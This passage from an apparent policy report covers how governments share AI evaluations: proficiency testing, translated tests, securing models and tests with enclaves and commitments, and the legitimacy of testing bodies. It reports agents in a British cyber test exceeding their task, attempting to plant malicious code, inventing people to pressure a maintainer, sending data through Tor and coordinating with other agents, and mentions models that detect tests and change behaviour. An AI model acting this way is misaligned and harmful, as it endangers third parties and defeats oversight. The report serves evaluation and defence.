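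| Pattern of disagreement | Success only at the first institute | Success only at the second | Difference in scores, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few disagreements, mostly in one direction | 17 tasks | 3 tasks | 7 ± 4.3 points |
| Many disagreements in both directions | 57 tasks | 43 tasks | 7 ± 9.8 points |

In the first pattern, something in the second institute's procedure probably made the model fail, so staff can start by reading the transcripts of those 17 tasks. In the second, the model's answers seem to vary so much between runs that the seven-point gap may be due to chance. Each institute should therefore run the test several times to see how often its own results disagree.

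Repeated runs need a more complex analysis. According to its abstract, NIST's report AI 800-3 uses data from 22 AI models and three benchmarks to demonstrate statistical models that estimate uncertainty more efficiently than common methods. These statistical models also estimate how difficult each task is and how much different factors contribute to the variation in scores.

### Using proficiency tests to decide who may test

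Proficiency testing checks the laboratories themselves. An organiser sends them samples without revealing the correct values, then scores the results they report. The organiser may know the correct values in advance or derive them from the participants' results, according to *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet from Eurachem, a network of analytical chemists.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) uses these tests to decide which laboratories may analyse samples for it, including samples from suspected chemical attacks. Participants have to identify chemicals, so the organisers grade their answers instead of calculating E_n. The 58th test of environmental samples ran from October 2025 to March 2026 and had seven hidden chemicals. OPCW (2026) reports that 12 of the 25 regular participants identified all seven with good enough evidence and received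 an A. Eight received a B, three a C and two a D.

Laboratories must also support each chemical they name with adequate data. Hungary's laboratory reported all seven chemicals but received a D because its data didn't adequately support any of them. An AI institute that reports a dangerous capability without transcripts to support the finding would fail by the same standard.

OPCW members share the work of running the tests. In the 58th test, a South Korean laboratory helped to prepare the samples and a Spanish one helped to evaluate the results. The OPCW graded both laboratories. A Dutch accreditation body has approved the OPCW's own laboratory to run such tests. Participants in the 58th test had two weeks to comment on their results. A laboratory that makes an error must explain the cause and what it has done about it before it can enter the next test.

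To become a designated laboratory, a candidate needs accreditation for its quality system and must have taken part in at least three of the last five tests. Its last three grades must be three As, or two As and a B. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, including China, Iran, Russia and the United States. Four were temporarily suspended in March 2026 and could not receive real samples.

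New laboratories can take part too, as trial participants who receive no grade. Kenya's government chemists did this in the 58th test and reported four of the seven chemicals, three of them with sufficient evidence. The OPCW also pairs laboratories so that staff can train at a more experienced one, according to its *Designated Laboratories*.

AI institutes have no equivalent. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme NIST launched in 2026 that evaluates models on data kept hidden from them, but it tests the models and not the people testing them. To make blind samples for institutes, organisers could send out transcripts that experts have already marked and check whether each institute marks them correctly. They could also retrain a small open-weight model to have a particular ability that it shows only under certain conditions, and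 see which institutes find it. Passing would show that an institute has basic skill, though a frontier model may hide its abilities in ways the organisers didn't think of.

### Where the comparison with physical measurement fails

AI testing has no agreed reference values. Even for the kilogram, national laboratories rely on a consensus value, and BIPM introduced the third such value in March 2026. But the uncertainty of the previous value was only 20 micrograms, or 20 parts in a billion, and the laboratories agree on what they are measuring. AI institutes may not agree on what counts as hacking ability, or on how much help a model should get during a test.

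An average of several institutes' scores could also be a bad reference value for a dangerous ability. In a key comparison, a result far from the others is probably an error, but in an AI test, the institute with the highest score may have been the best at elicitation. If four teams get a model to complete 20% of a set of attacks and a fifth gets it to complete 60% without cheating, the fifth result is the most useful warning. Institutes should use E_n to check that their procedures match on fixed settings, and treat the best valid score as a separate finding.

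A metal weight stays much the same as it travels between laboratories. An open-weight model is even better, because every institute can check that it has an identical file. But the developer of a closed model can change it or its safeguards during the comparison, and outsiders may not be able to tell. Sending an object round the participants in a key comparison can also take up to 18 months, and by then developers would have replaced the model.

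Unlike a weight, a model may also behave differently if it detects a test. If one institute's tasks look more artificial than another's, the model may behave better there, and the two scores will differ. If both look artificial, the scores may agree and both be wrong. Agreement between laboratories therefore shows that they can repeat each other's work, but not that the test predicts how the model will behave in real use.

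### Whether a translated test measures the same thing

Translation adds another source of error, and a low score alone doesn't show whether the model, the translation or the judge is at fault. Bilingual experts can help find the cause by doing a sample of the tasks in both languages. Estimates of each task's difficulty also help. If several models do well on most of the translated test but fail the same few tasks, which they pass in English, the translation of those tasks needs rechecking.

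These checks matter most for dangerous capabilities, where few tests exist in languages other than English. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Benchmarks for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are especially concentrated in English. The Forum represents companies that would benefit if governments did more of this work, but the joint tests also found weaker safeguards outside English.

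English-only tests can miss safeguard failures that occur when a user writes in another language, mixes languages or uses a different script. They can also underestimate a model's capabilities, because some technical knowledge is mainly available in other languages. The Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. If a dangerous request in Korean gets through, testers need to know whether the model failed to refuse it or a separate filter failed to recognise it, because the developer would fix each problem differently.

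Even a perfectly translated test may not measure the same risk. Testers of dangerous capabilities want to measure uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Someone who reads only Kiswahili may find much less technical material through an ordinary web search than an English speaker would, so the same answer from the model could give the Kiswahili speaker more uplift. The Forum therefore wants testers to build a separate baseline for each language, using the search results and reference works available in it. The danger also depends on local conditions, such as whether a country controls the sale of biological materials.

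Few people can write such tests, because they must be both fluent in the language and expert in the weapon or type of attack. Export controls may also restrict who can see the material. The Forum suggests testing a few languages in full, more languages at a basic level, and the rest for a minimum level of safety. It chooses the languages by factors such as the number of speakers and the presence of likely attackers. Tests of jailbreaks should cover more languages, since an attacker can use any language that gets past the safeguards.

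A translated test can be contaminated even if the translation was never published, because the model may have seen the English original in training. For high-risk subjects, a test could include a small set of tasks in both languages for comparison, and native-speaking experts could write new tasks for the rest.

### Checking a contributed test before using it

Before a government relies on results from several hosts, the institutes could check its test in stages, each isolating one source of disagreement between results. The OECD checks chemical test methods in a similar way, through ring trials.

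1. **Check the tasks.** Two experts who know the language and the subject review every task and marking rule separately. For a translated test, they also do a sample in both languages.
2. **Compare the marking.** Every institute marks the same stored answers, including some whose correct marks only the organiser knows. Nobody runs a model at this stage, so any disagreement must come from the judges or the marking rules.
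3. **Run an open-weight model.** Each institute runs an identical copy with the same prompts, limits and tools, and everyone scores the answers in the same way. Apart from random variation, any remaining differences come from the institutes' software or how they run the model.
4. **Investigate differences.** The organiser asks institutes to check odd results without telling them the size or direction of the error, then compares the results task by task.
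5. **Try to get the best performance.** Each institute uses its own methods within a stated budget of time and computing power. It reports this score separately from the one with fixed settings.
6. **Test the frontier model.** Ideally, two institutes run the test. If only one has access, another can at least mark its transcripts again.

The institutes should repeat the marking comparison whenever they change the judge, and the open-weight run whenever they change the software. The first five stages don't need access to an unreleased model, so institutes can finish them before a developer offers one. If they wait until the model arrives, they may spend much of a two-week testing period finding out why their software gives different results.

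## Protecting models, tests and findings that cross borders

Running one government's test on another country's model brings together secrets that their owners would normally keep apart. A leak of any of these secrets could harm people who had no part in the evaluation.

### What can leak and who it harms

The most damaging leak would be of a model's weights, because a thief could run the model indefinitely and train away its refusals. Research access has led to such a leak before. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and its weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, as Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) recount in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Their paper comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

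Few foreign testers hold a model's weights, but a login to a version with reduced safeguards is also worth stealing because it gives an attacker the model's full abilities for as long as the login works. Even ordinary access allows distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk and training another model to imitate them. OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek may have done this to its models.

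A leaked test harms the government that wrote it and everyone who relies on later scores. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it examined. The marking guide for a test on biological weapons may be dangerous because it contains correct answers. A test can also reveal what a state knows and fears. If a government submits 50 tasks on attacking one brand of power-grid controller, a reader could guess that the country uses that brand and is worried about it.

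Leaked findings can harm people far from where the test took place. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software during a test, an attacker who sees the transcript can use the flaw against anyone who hasn't fixed it. A list of what each model does well would also help an attacker choose which one to use.

Attackers target evaluators as well as developers. In August METR (2026), an American nonprofit that tests AI agents, disclosed that thieves had stolen one of its access keys in March and used a substantial amount of its credit. The key worked only for public models. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to read internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

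An agent under test can also uncover confidential information about its testers. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research timeline. A developer that read the transcripts of such a test would learn this too.

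#### Risks from the contributed test itself

A test package often includes code, such as scoring scripts and simulated tools, that the host has to run on its own computers. The code might contain malware, or a mistake that exposes other governments' tests on the same system. The host should run each package in a separate, isolated environment with no stored passwords and no internet access.

The tasks can be a threat even if the code is clean. A government that wants to help a company at home could write prompts that coax the model into revealing its hidden instructions or pieces of its training data. It could also ask for thousands of long, detailed answers, which would be useful for distillation. The host can limit the number and length of answers and have speakers of the language read the tasks first. An honest government loses little from these checks, though it should ask the host to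 apply them to everyone.

### RUSI's framework for outside access

Hurel and colleagues developed their framework through three workshops in late 2025 and consultations with individual experts, which together involved 39 people. They sort the dangers of outside access into seven categories. Four are stealing a model, learning enough to rebuild it, tampering with it, and getting past its safeguards. The other three are accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that stays open after the work has ended. They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible result of these dangers.

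They then rate how much each type of access contributes to each danger. The table gives some of their ratings.

| Type of access | Model theft | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries and reading answers | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
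| Seeing evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Using the computers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous type, since an intruder could plant a hidden fault that affects every later user. But the fourth row matters most to a government that only contributes tests. Although it never handles the model, it may receive results that are easy to expose by accident, so it needs secure storage and trained staff before it asks for transcripts.

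For each danger, the framework lists technical, procedural and contractual protections. Logins should expire automatically, for example, and evaluators should use hardware security keys. Contracts should require that data be destroyed and that evaluators tell the developer within an agreed number of hours if they discover a dangerous capability.

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Google supported the project, which covered private evaluators of closed models and not government regulators. The framework is also mainly about protecting the developer's secrets. None of its seven categories covers a developer learning the test questions, and it makes developers responsible for all the technical protections. A contributing government would need to add a similar list for its own secrets, covering where the host stores the tasks, who can read them and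 how the government can confirm their deletion.

### Staff visits, restricted interfaces and contracts

The simplest way to test a model without moving it across a border is to send the testers to it. Vetted staff work on the developer's premises, use its computers and take home only what the developer has agreed to release. They can examine the model in depth while the weights stay in place. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call on-site evaluation the preferred format but say that it is currently unfeasible. A foreign government may also need the developer's home state to clear its staff. Bringing the test into a building that the developer controls could expose the test to the developer.

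Remote testers can work through a restricted interface, which the developer can limit to the queries a particular test needs and close on a fixed date. Testers can also be given access to more than the model's answers. Tlaie and Farrell describe "de facto white-box" access, in which testers run whatever analyses they like on a model's internals but cannot copy its parameters. This suits institutes looking for hidden behaviour. But the developer can read every prompt sent through an ordinary programming interface, so such an interface gives the test much less protection than the model.

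Contracts cover part of that gap. Developers can promise not to log the prompts or use them in training. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that such promises have long kept outsiders' prompts confidential. *Double Blind Evals*, which all three also worked on, points out that a promise can't rule out an accidental leak into later training. Promises are also difficult to enforce, because a model trained on the prompts would just score better a few months later, and a government would struggle to prove why, perhaps in a foreign court. The contract should therefore set a deletion date, require notice of any breach and settle what happens if the home state demands the files.

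A government can also limit the damage from a leak by splitting its held-out test into sets and using only one at a time. MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes benchmarks, keeps a reserve of prompts for its AILuminate safety benchmark that no model has processed. Once a set has gone through a developer's ordinary interface, its owner should treat it as partly exposed, however good the contract. Another easy precaution is to put a unique random phrase in each set. If a later model can complete the phrase, it was probably trained on the file.

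### Proving that a secret test hasn't changed

Keeping a test secret can create suspicion. If a model does badly, the developer may think the government rewrote the questions or moved the pass mark after seeing the answers. A government can guard against this by publishing a cryptographic commitment before the evaluation begins.

To make one, it uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the fingerprint to the file, or find two files with the same fingerprint. The government adds a long random number to its test and publishes only the hash of the two together:

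c = H(m ‖ r)

Here m is the test, r is the random number, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. After the evaluation, the government reveals m and r. Anyone can then repeat the calculation, and if the result is c, the government must have fixed that exact test by the day it published c.

The random number, r, prevents guessing. If a government committed to a whole-number pass mark from 0 to 100 without using r, the developer could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. If r is 256 bits long, there are 2²⁵⁶ possible values of r for each pass mark, too many for any computer to try.

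A matching hash doesn't prove that the test was any good, that it stayed secret or that the host ran it. A dishonest government could also publish commitments to several versions and later reveal the most convenient one, so each test should have a single entry in a public register.

Revealing the whole test would make it useless for the next model. The government can avoid this by committing to each task with a separate hash, so that it needs to reveal only some of them. Suppose it secretly replaced 20 of its 200 scored tasks after seeing the answers. If the developer chooses 20 tasks at random for the government to reveal, there is about an 89% chance that they include at least one replacement, which won't match the original hash. The other 180 tasks stay secret.

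### Running the test in a secure enclave

Commitments protect a test's integrity, but the host or the developer still has to read the test to run it. A secure enclave could let them run it without reading it. An enclave is a hardware-protected computing environment whose operator can't read its contents and whose software outsiders can check. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key. It can also sign a fingerprint of the software it is running, a process called attestation. The signature depends on secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm the chip is genuine.

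Trask and colleagues set out an evaluation in which the developer never sees the test and the evaluator never sees the weights:

1. The developer prepares its model and the evaluator prepares its tasks and scoring code.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other advantage.
3. Both ask for the signed fingerprint and compare it with that of the software they expected.
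4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange a mock model or a few mock tasks to develop it with.
5. Each side uploads its code and its secret files through an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. The owner can black out confidential parts if software confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the parties have chosen and shuts down.

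#### What the pilots achieved

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran the first pilot in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the partners used stand-ins for their real secrets. The model was GPT-2, which was already public, and the test was five rows from a biology dataset. The whole process took 28 minutes. The computers took 71 seconds to transfer the files, run the test and return the result, and the partners spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

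In a larger test, described in *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) at Cambridge ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in an Amazon enclave, using 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. The enclave had no graphics chip, so the model ran at only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without one and $0.12 on the graphics chip. Using the slower type of processor therefore raised the cost about 22-fold, and adding the enclave slightly more than doubled it again.

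The model had to be compressed to fit into memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. A government that tests a compressed copy should therefore be careful about applying the result to the full model.

The enclave publishes a record that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the tasks. When the developer later offers the model to customers from another enclave, they can also use this record to check that it is the model that got that score. This would address contributing governments' worry that hosts and developers might test one version and sell another.

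The first pilots in which both sides had real secrets to protect took place in 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model well behind the frontier. AVERI, an American nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with AILuminate prompts from the reserve set, on subjects that included cyberattacks and weapons. Singapore's AI institute then used its own private prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. The pilots show that a government can hide its test from a developer in this way, but Trask and colleagues published neither the scores nor the number of prompts, so it is unclear how well the method would work in a large evaluation.

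NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' files, and expects the research to inform voluntary standards. The same software has been useful outside AI testing. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes how it gave outside researchers access in 2023 to private viewing data from the French video platform Dailymotion.

#### What an enclave doesn't protect

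An enclave's guarantees can fail if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together against the user. In the 2026 pilots, Google was the cloud provider, the model under test was its own, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this arrangement. Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system but couldn't rebuild it to confirm the fingerprint.

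A third company could run the enclave, as Microsoft did in 2024, but the developer would then have to send its weights to a competitor's data centre. Changing the cloud provider also might not satisfy every government, because Google, Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are all American. A government that wants to hide its tasks from the United States would have to believe that the US government couldn't get these companies to cooperate.

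Some information leaks even when the hardware works. The developer may learn how long the test ran. Researchers have found ways to infer an enclave's contents from side effects such as timing, and larger groups of chips produce more of these to observe. The evaluator may receive the model's answers, so it could use them for distillation or ask for dangerous instructions. A developer that can't see the prompts can't watch for this, so it must choose its evaluators carefully and limit how much they can ask.

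#### Why long tests with tools are difficult

The 2026 pilots used one graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues say frontier models will need clusters of enclaves with encrypted connections, which they plan to work on next.

Agents are also harder to test in an enclave, because it stays private by blocking nearly all outside connections. An agent in a hacking test may need to download tools or attack a network of simulated computers. The testers would have to bring the tools and the network inside the enclave, and both sides would have to review the code. Trask and colleagues already regard legal agreements and code review as a bigger obstacle than computing power.

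Faults are also harder to find in an enclave. If it releases only a total score, nobody will notice mistakes like the wrong file name in the Network's joint tests, so the test's owner should receive the transcripts. For now, enclaves are best suited to sets of written questions with short answers.

### When the test environment is the hazard

An agent can cause a leak, or something worse, without any outside attacker. In July 2026, agents in a British cyber test acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in which the agents had to solve challenges on simulated networks. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to find out what the models could do at their best.

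In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm in the real world, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

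The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it three days later, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within an hour. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation. Some instructions were also faulty and led agents to treat the challenge as unsolvable by the intended route, although this doesn't explain every case.

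An agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. This is especially worrying for governments that share tests. An open connection can expose a held-out test to the whole internet, and it can spoil later runs because the agents no longer start from the same position.

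AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to control internet access more tightly, monitor evaluations while they ran and redesign tests on the assumption that a model might exceed its task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI had made these changes, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluations. Three weeks later, AISI (2026) stated the principle behind the changes, that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

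Other testers had similar failures. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems, then found a fourth in transcripts the search had missed. An outside partner had built the tests and connected them to the internet by mistake. A host that accepts a foreign government's hacking test takes the same risk, and should check every connection itself even if the documents describe the test as isolated. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but shared one failure: "they weren't being monitored".

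An agreement on a shared test should therefore specify who watches the run, who can stop it and who tells the victims. Three different governments may hold these roles if the test's author, the host and the victim are in different countries.

### What institutes with access can share with others

After the July incident, AISI told GitHub, where the malicious code had appeared, before it told the public. It also contacted other affected parties and planned an independent review with METR. This is tiered disclosure, in which each recipient gets the information it needs when it can use that information without endangering others. AISI's regular work also depends on tiered disclosure. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes AISI specialists who look for weaknesses in companies' safeguards and help strengthen them, which means telling the company about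 a weakness before anyone who might exploit it.

Suppose an institute finds that an unreleased model can break into a database program that hospitals use in dozens of countries. It could divide the finding like this:

| Recipient | Information | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Full transcripts and the settings used | Immediately |
| The database's maker | The flaw and how to reproduce it | Immediately |
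| Other countries' cyber agencies | The affected product, how serious the flaw is and how to reduce the danger | Before the fix, if they can keep it secret |
| AI institutes without access | The ability found, the type of test, the approximate score and the uncertainty | Before the model's release |
| The public | Method and results, without a working attack | After most users have installed the fix |

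The third row matters most to governments that can't test the model. A hospital regulator needs to know which program to disconnect, but it doesn't need the transcript. An institute can often give such a warning without naming the model, which may make the developer more willing to allow it.

The institute's agreement with the developer can delay the warning if it forbids sharing without permission, so it should include an exception for urgent threats to safety from the start. The home state may also cause delay by wanting its own agencies to see the findings first, as American officials did in the September dispute. Intelligence services usually need the supplier's consent before they pass on a secret, and a finding based partly on classified information would be held up for the same reason. Writing the warning separately from the evidence, using only unclassified facts, would help.

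A government that receives only a warning has to take it on trust. The institute that issued the warning can provide evidence by letting a visiting specialist read the transcripts on its premises, or by sending the other country's institute a sample to grade again, with the dangerous details removed. It can also publish a cryptographic commitment to the full report, which would let it show years later that it hadn't altered the report.

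Much of what an institute learns isn't secret. It can share its testing software, its designs for isolated environments and its rules for detecting when an agent does something it shouldn't. These would help another institute test open-weight models safely, even if it has no special access. AISI said it was publicising its mistakes partly so that others could learn from them.

### Matching the protection to the test

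Strong protection is expensive and makes errors harder to spot, so protecting every test like a weapons secret would be wasteful. The following combinations are a reasonable starting point.

| Type of test | Main danger | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark in a local language | Contamination | Ordinary interface, plus a small held-out set |
| Private test with harmless content | The developer learns the tasks | Contract against retention, several held-out sets, separate commitments to each task |
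| Written questions about weapons or cyberattacks | Dangerous questions and answers | Enclave or a secure site, vetted markers, public scores only |
| Agent with hacking tools | Attacks on real systems, leaks of unpatched flaws | Closed network, live monitoring, tiered disclosure |
| Test based on secret intelligence | Exposure of sources | Cleared staff on a government or developer site, with only the conclusion shared |

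One test can fall into more than one row. In the mobile-payment example, the written tasks could run in an enclave, with the transcripts going only to the central bank. The host would do better to run the mock-app tasks on its own closed network, where someone watches the agent and can stop it, and accept that its staff will see those tasks.

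## What makes other governments accept an evaluation's verdict

A government that has never seen the model, the secret test tasks or the transcripts may still have to act on an evaluation's result, for example by deciding whether its hospitals can use the model. It might trust the measurements but reject the verdict, because a verdict such as "safe enough to release" also depends on a decision about how much risk is acceptable, and another country may have made that decision.

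Political theorists discuss this problem in terms of legitimacy. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two kinds. An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to make rules and penalize those who break them, and sociological legitimacy if people widely believe it has that right. An institution can have one kind without the other. Governments might trust a secretive testing body because it has been lucky for years, or distrust a well-run one because of the country it is in.

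### Who has a say, how the work is done and what it achieves

Legitimacy matters most when an institution's decisions go against someone's interests. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, describes it as a reason for people to comply with a policy even when they dislike it and could easily avoid the penalty. He distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from responding to the wishes of the people governed, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their common problems. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds throughput legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the process in between, judged by its efficiency, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation.

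In AI testing, input legitimacy depends on which governments chose the harms to test for, the languages to test in and the pass mark. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether the testers followed their stated procedure and treated every developer alike. Output legitimacy depends on whether they found real dangers in time for someone to act.

Schmidt (2019), in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, argues that good results can make up for little participation, and strong participation for poor results, but that good procedure can't make up for a lack of either. Bad procedure, however, can damage both. The European Commission under Jacques Santer, for example, resigned in 1999 over nepotism and abusive contracts, and the scandal overshadowed its achievements. Scharpf is more doubtful about such trade-offs. He thinks that, at least within democratic states, strength in one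 source of legitimacy can't fully replace another. On either view, an institute with excellent published methods won't satisfy a government whose main worry it never tested. And if an institute secretly went easy on a model from its own country, other governments would have reason to doubt all its earlier scores.

Procedure matters more in AI testing because results are hard to judge. If no disaster follows a release, the tests may have worked, or the model may never have been dangerous. But even complete openness about procedure has limits. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for overseeing AI, from courtroom sentencing software to the UK AI Security Institute. Disclosure would largely solve the problem with secret sentencing software, because a trained reviewer could understand how it works. It helps less with a frontier model that detects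 a test and changes its behaviour, because the testers themselves may not know that the model is doing this.

Rost also distinguishes between giving people reasons they could accept and giving them a way to challenge a decision. In the six cases, both came under strain more consistently than the ability to correct an AI system. These are one analyst's ratings, which Rost offers as hypotheses. Still, the distinction is useful for AI testing, because an institute can clearly explain a pass mark to foreign governments that have no way to contest it.

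### Buchanan and Keohane's standard applied to AI testing

Buchanan and Keohane reject the simplest test of an international body's legitimacy, which is whether states have agreed to it. They argue that many governments don't represent their own people, and that a weak state may agree only because staying out would do it too much harm. Requiring every state's consent would also, in their words, give a "legitimacy veto to tyrannies". They reject worldwide democracy as a requirement too, because there is no global public or political system to support it.

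Their alternative, the Complex Standard, combines the continuing consent of democratic states with three conditions on a body's conduct and a requirement that outsiders can examine and challenge the body. Not every democracy has to consent. The three conditions are matters of degree, so a body that meets more of them has a stronger claim to legitimacy. The table applies the standard to a body that tests AI.

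| Requirement | Meaning for a testing body | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing consent of democratic states | Members regularly renew its mandate | Members stay only because leaving would cost them access to models |
| Minimal moral acceptability | It doesn't persist in violating basic human rights | It repeatedly withholds warnings about flaws that endanger lives abroad |
| Comparative benefit | It achieves things that national institutes and developers can't achieve alone | Another feasible arrangement would find far more |
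| Integrity | Its conduct matches its stated rules and goals | It treats models from powerful members more leniently |
| Openness to challenge | Outsiders can examine its reasons and dispute its goals | It gives no reasons for its pass marks |

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) offers a precedent for the warning sign about integrity. Buchanan and Keohane cite Randall Stone's finding that in the 1990s it relaxed its lending rules for countries with powerful patrons. They also warn that accountability is worth little if a body answers to the wrong people. The World Bank, for example, was highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. A testing body that depended on one home state for money and models could have the same problem.

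The standard applies to institutions that make rules, and an institute that only publishes advisory scores doesn't make any. Once regulators or buyers require models to pass its tests, it is in effect making rules. The Network's joint tests therefore need less justification than a shared pass mark would.

#### How much a tester can keep secret

Openness is the hardest requirement for AI testers to meet. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car, which gives the buyer reason to suspect a fault. By this reasoning, other governments should discount results from the American testing framework because it is unpublished.

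But a tester can have good reasons for secrecy that a car seller doesn't have. Publishing the tasks could spoil the test or help an attacker. Buchanan and Keohane allow for this by setting a very strong presumption in favor of transparency that an institution can rebut. They also accept that negotiators may take more extreme positions when the public is watching.

A testing body should therefore have to justify each secret separately. The United States could easily justify hiding its hacking tasks, but it would find it harder to give a security reason for hiding how a government qualifies as a "trusted partner" or how someone can appeal against a result.

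### The case for including other governments

The most direct argument for inclusion is that people everywhere bear the risks. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) makes this case for countries that can't build highly capable AI but will have to live with its effects. It adds that excluding these countries could anger citizens of richer countries, some of which have large immigrant communities from the excluded countries.

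Existing arrangements leave most countries out. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the G7 countries had joined all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, and that about a hundred states had joined none. Chesterman was principal researcher for the UN body that made the estimate. The count covers agreements and principles rather than tests, and it doesn't show that wider membership would have improved the initiatives.

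Bearing a risk also doesn't automatically entitle someone to a vote. Airline passengers have a strong interest in safe wings, but they don't vote on how engineers test them. They can still expect their own government to protect their interests. People in other countries have no such claim on the home state, and Buchanan and Keohane point out that even democracies tend to neglect foreigners' interests. An American agency deciding whether a model is safe enough will think first about American hospitals and banks.

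Local knowledge is another reason to include other governments. A government can point out a danger that nobody had asked about, as Kenya did when it contributed its fraud tasks, while native speakers hired as translators mostly work on the tasks they receive. A government can also act on the findings by warning banks or changing its rules.

Finally, governments are probably more likely to rely on a result they helped to produce. Their officials will know where the test is weak and can explain it at home. But officials who helped write a test may be reluctant to admit that it is bad, so someone outside the project should mark a sample of the answers again.

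### The case against, and some replies

#### Delay

Scharpf notes that giving more parties a veto generally reduces a government's ability to act. The same problem would affect a joint verdict. Suppose each member has a 95% chance of approving a report before the deadline, independently of the others. If all ten members must approve, the chance of meeting the deadline is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). With 40 members it is about 13%. But if approval from any seven of the ten is enough, the chance is above 99%.

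The delay therefore comes mostly from the veto, and a body can include more governments without giving each a veto. Members can also agree on which harms to test for and which methods to use before a model arrives. This wouldn't help with a new danger that appears during testing, so the testers would still need authority to issue urgent warnings on their own.

#### Dilution

A large group may agree only on something vague. An NGO expert writing in *Global AI Governance* (2025) criticises the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-backed forum open to governments, companies and civil society, for both diluted consensus and domination by the powerful. Wide participation apparently did not secure equal influence either.

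A shared pass mark is at serious risk of being weakened, because the members who want the lowest one can hold out for it. The tests themselves are at less risk, because adding a Kiswahili fraud test doesn't make a biological weapons test any easier, although both draw on the same staff and computing time. Members who disagree about the conclusion can publish their own from the same data.

#### Tests as trade barriers

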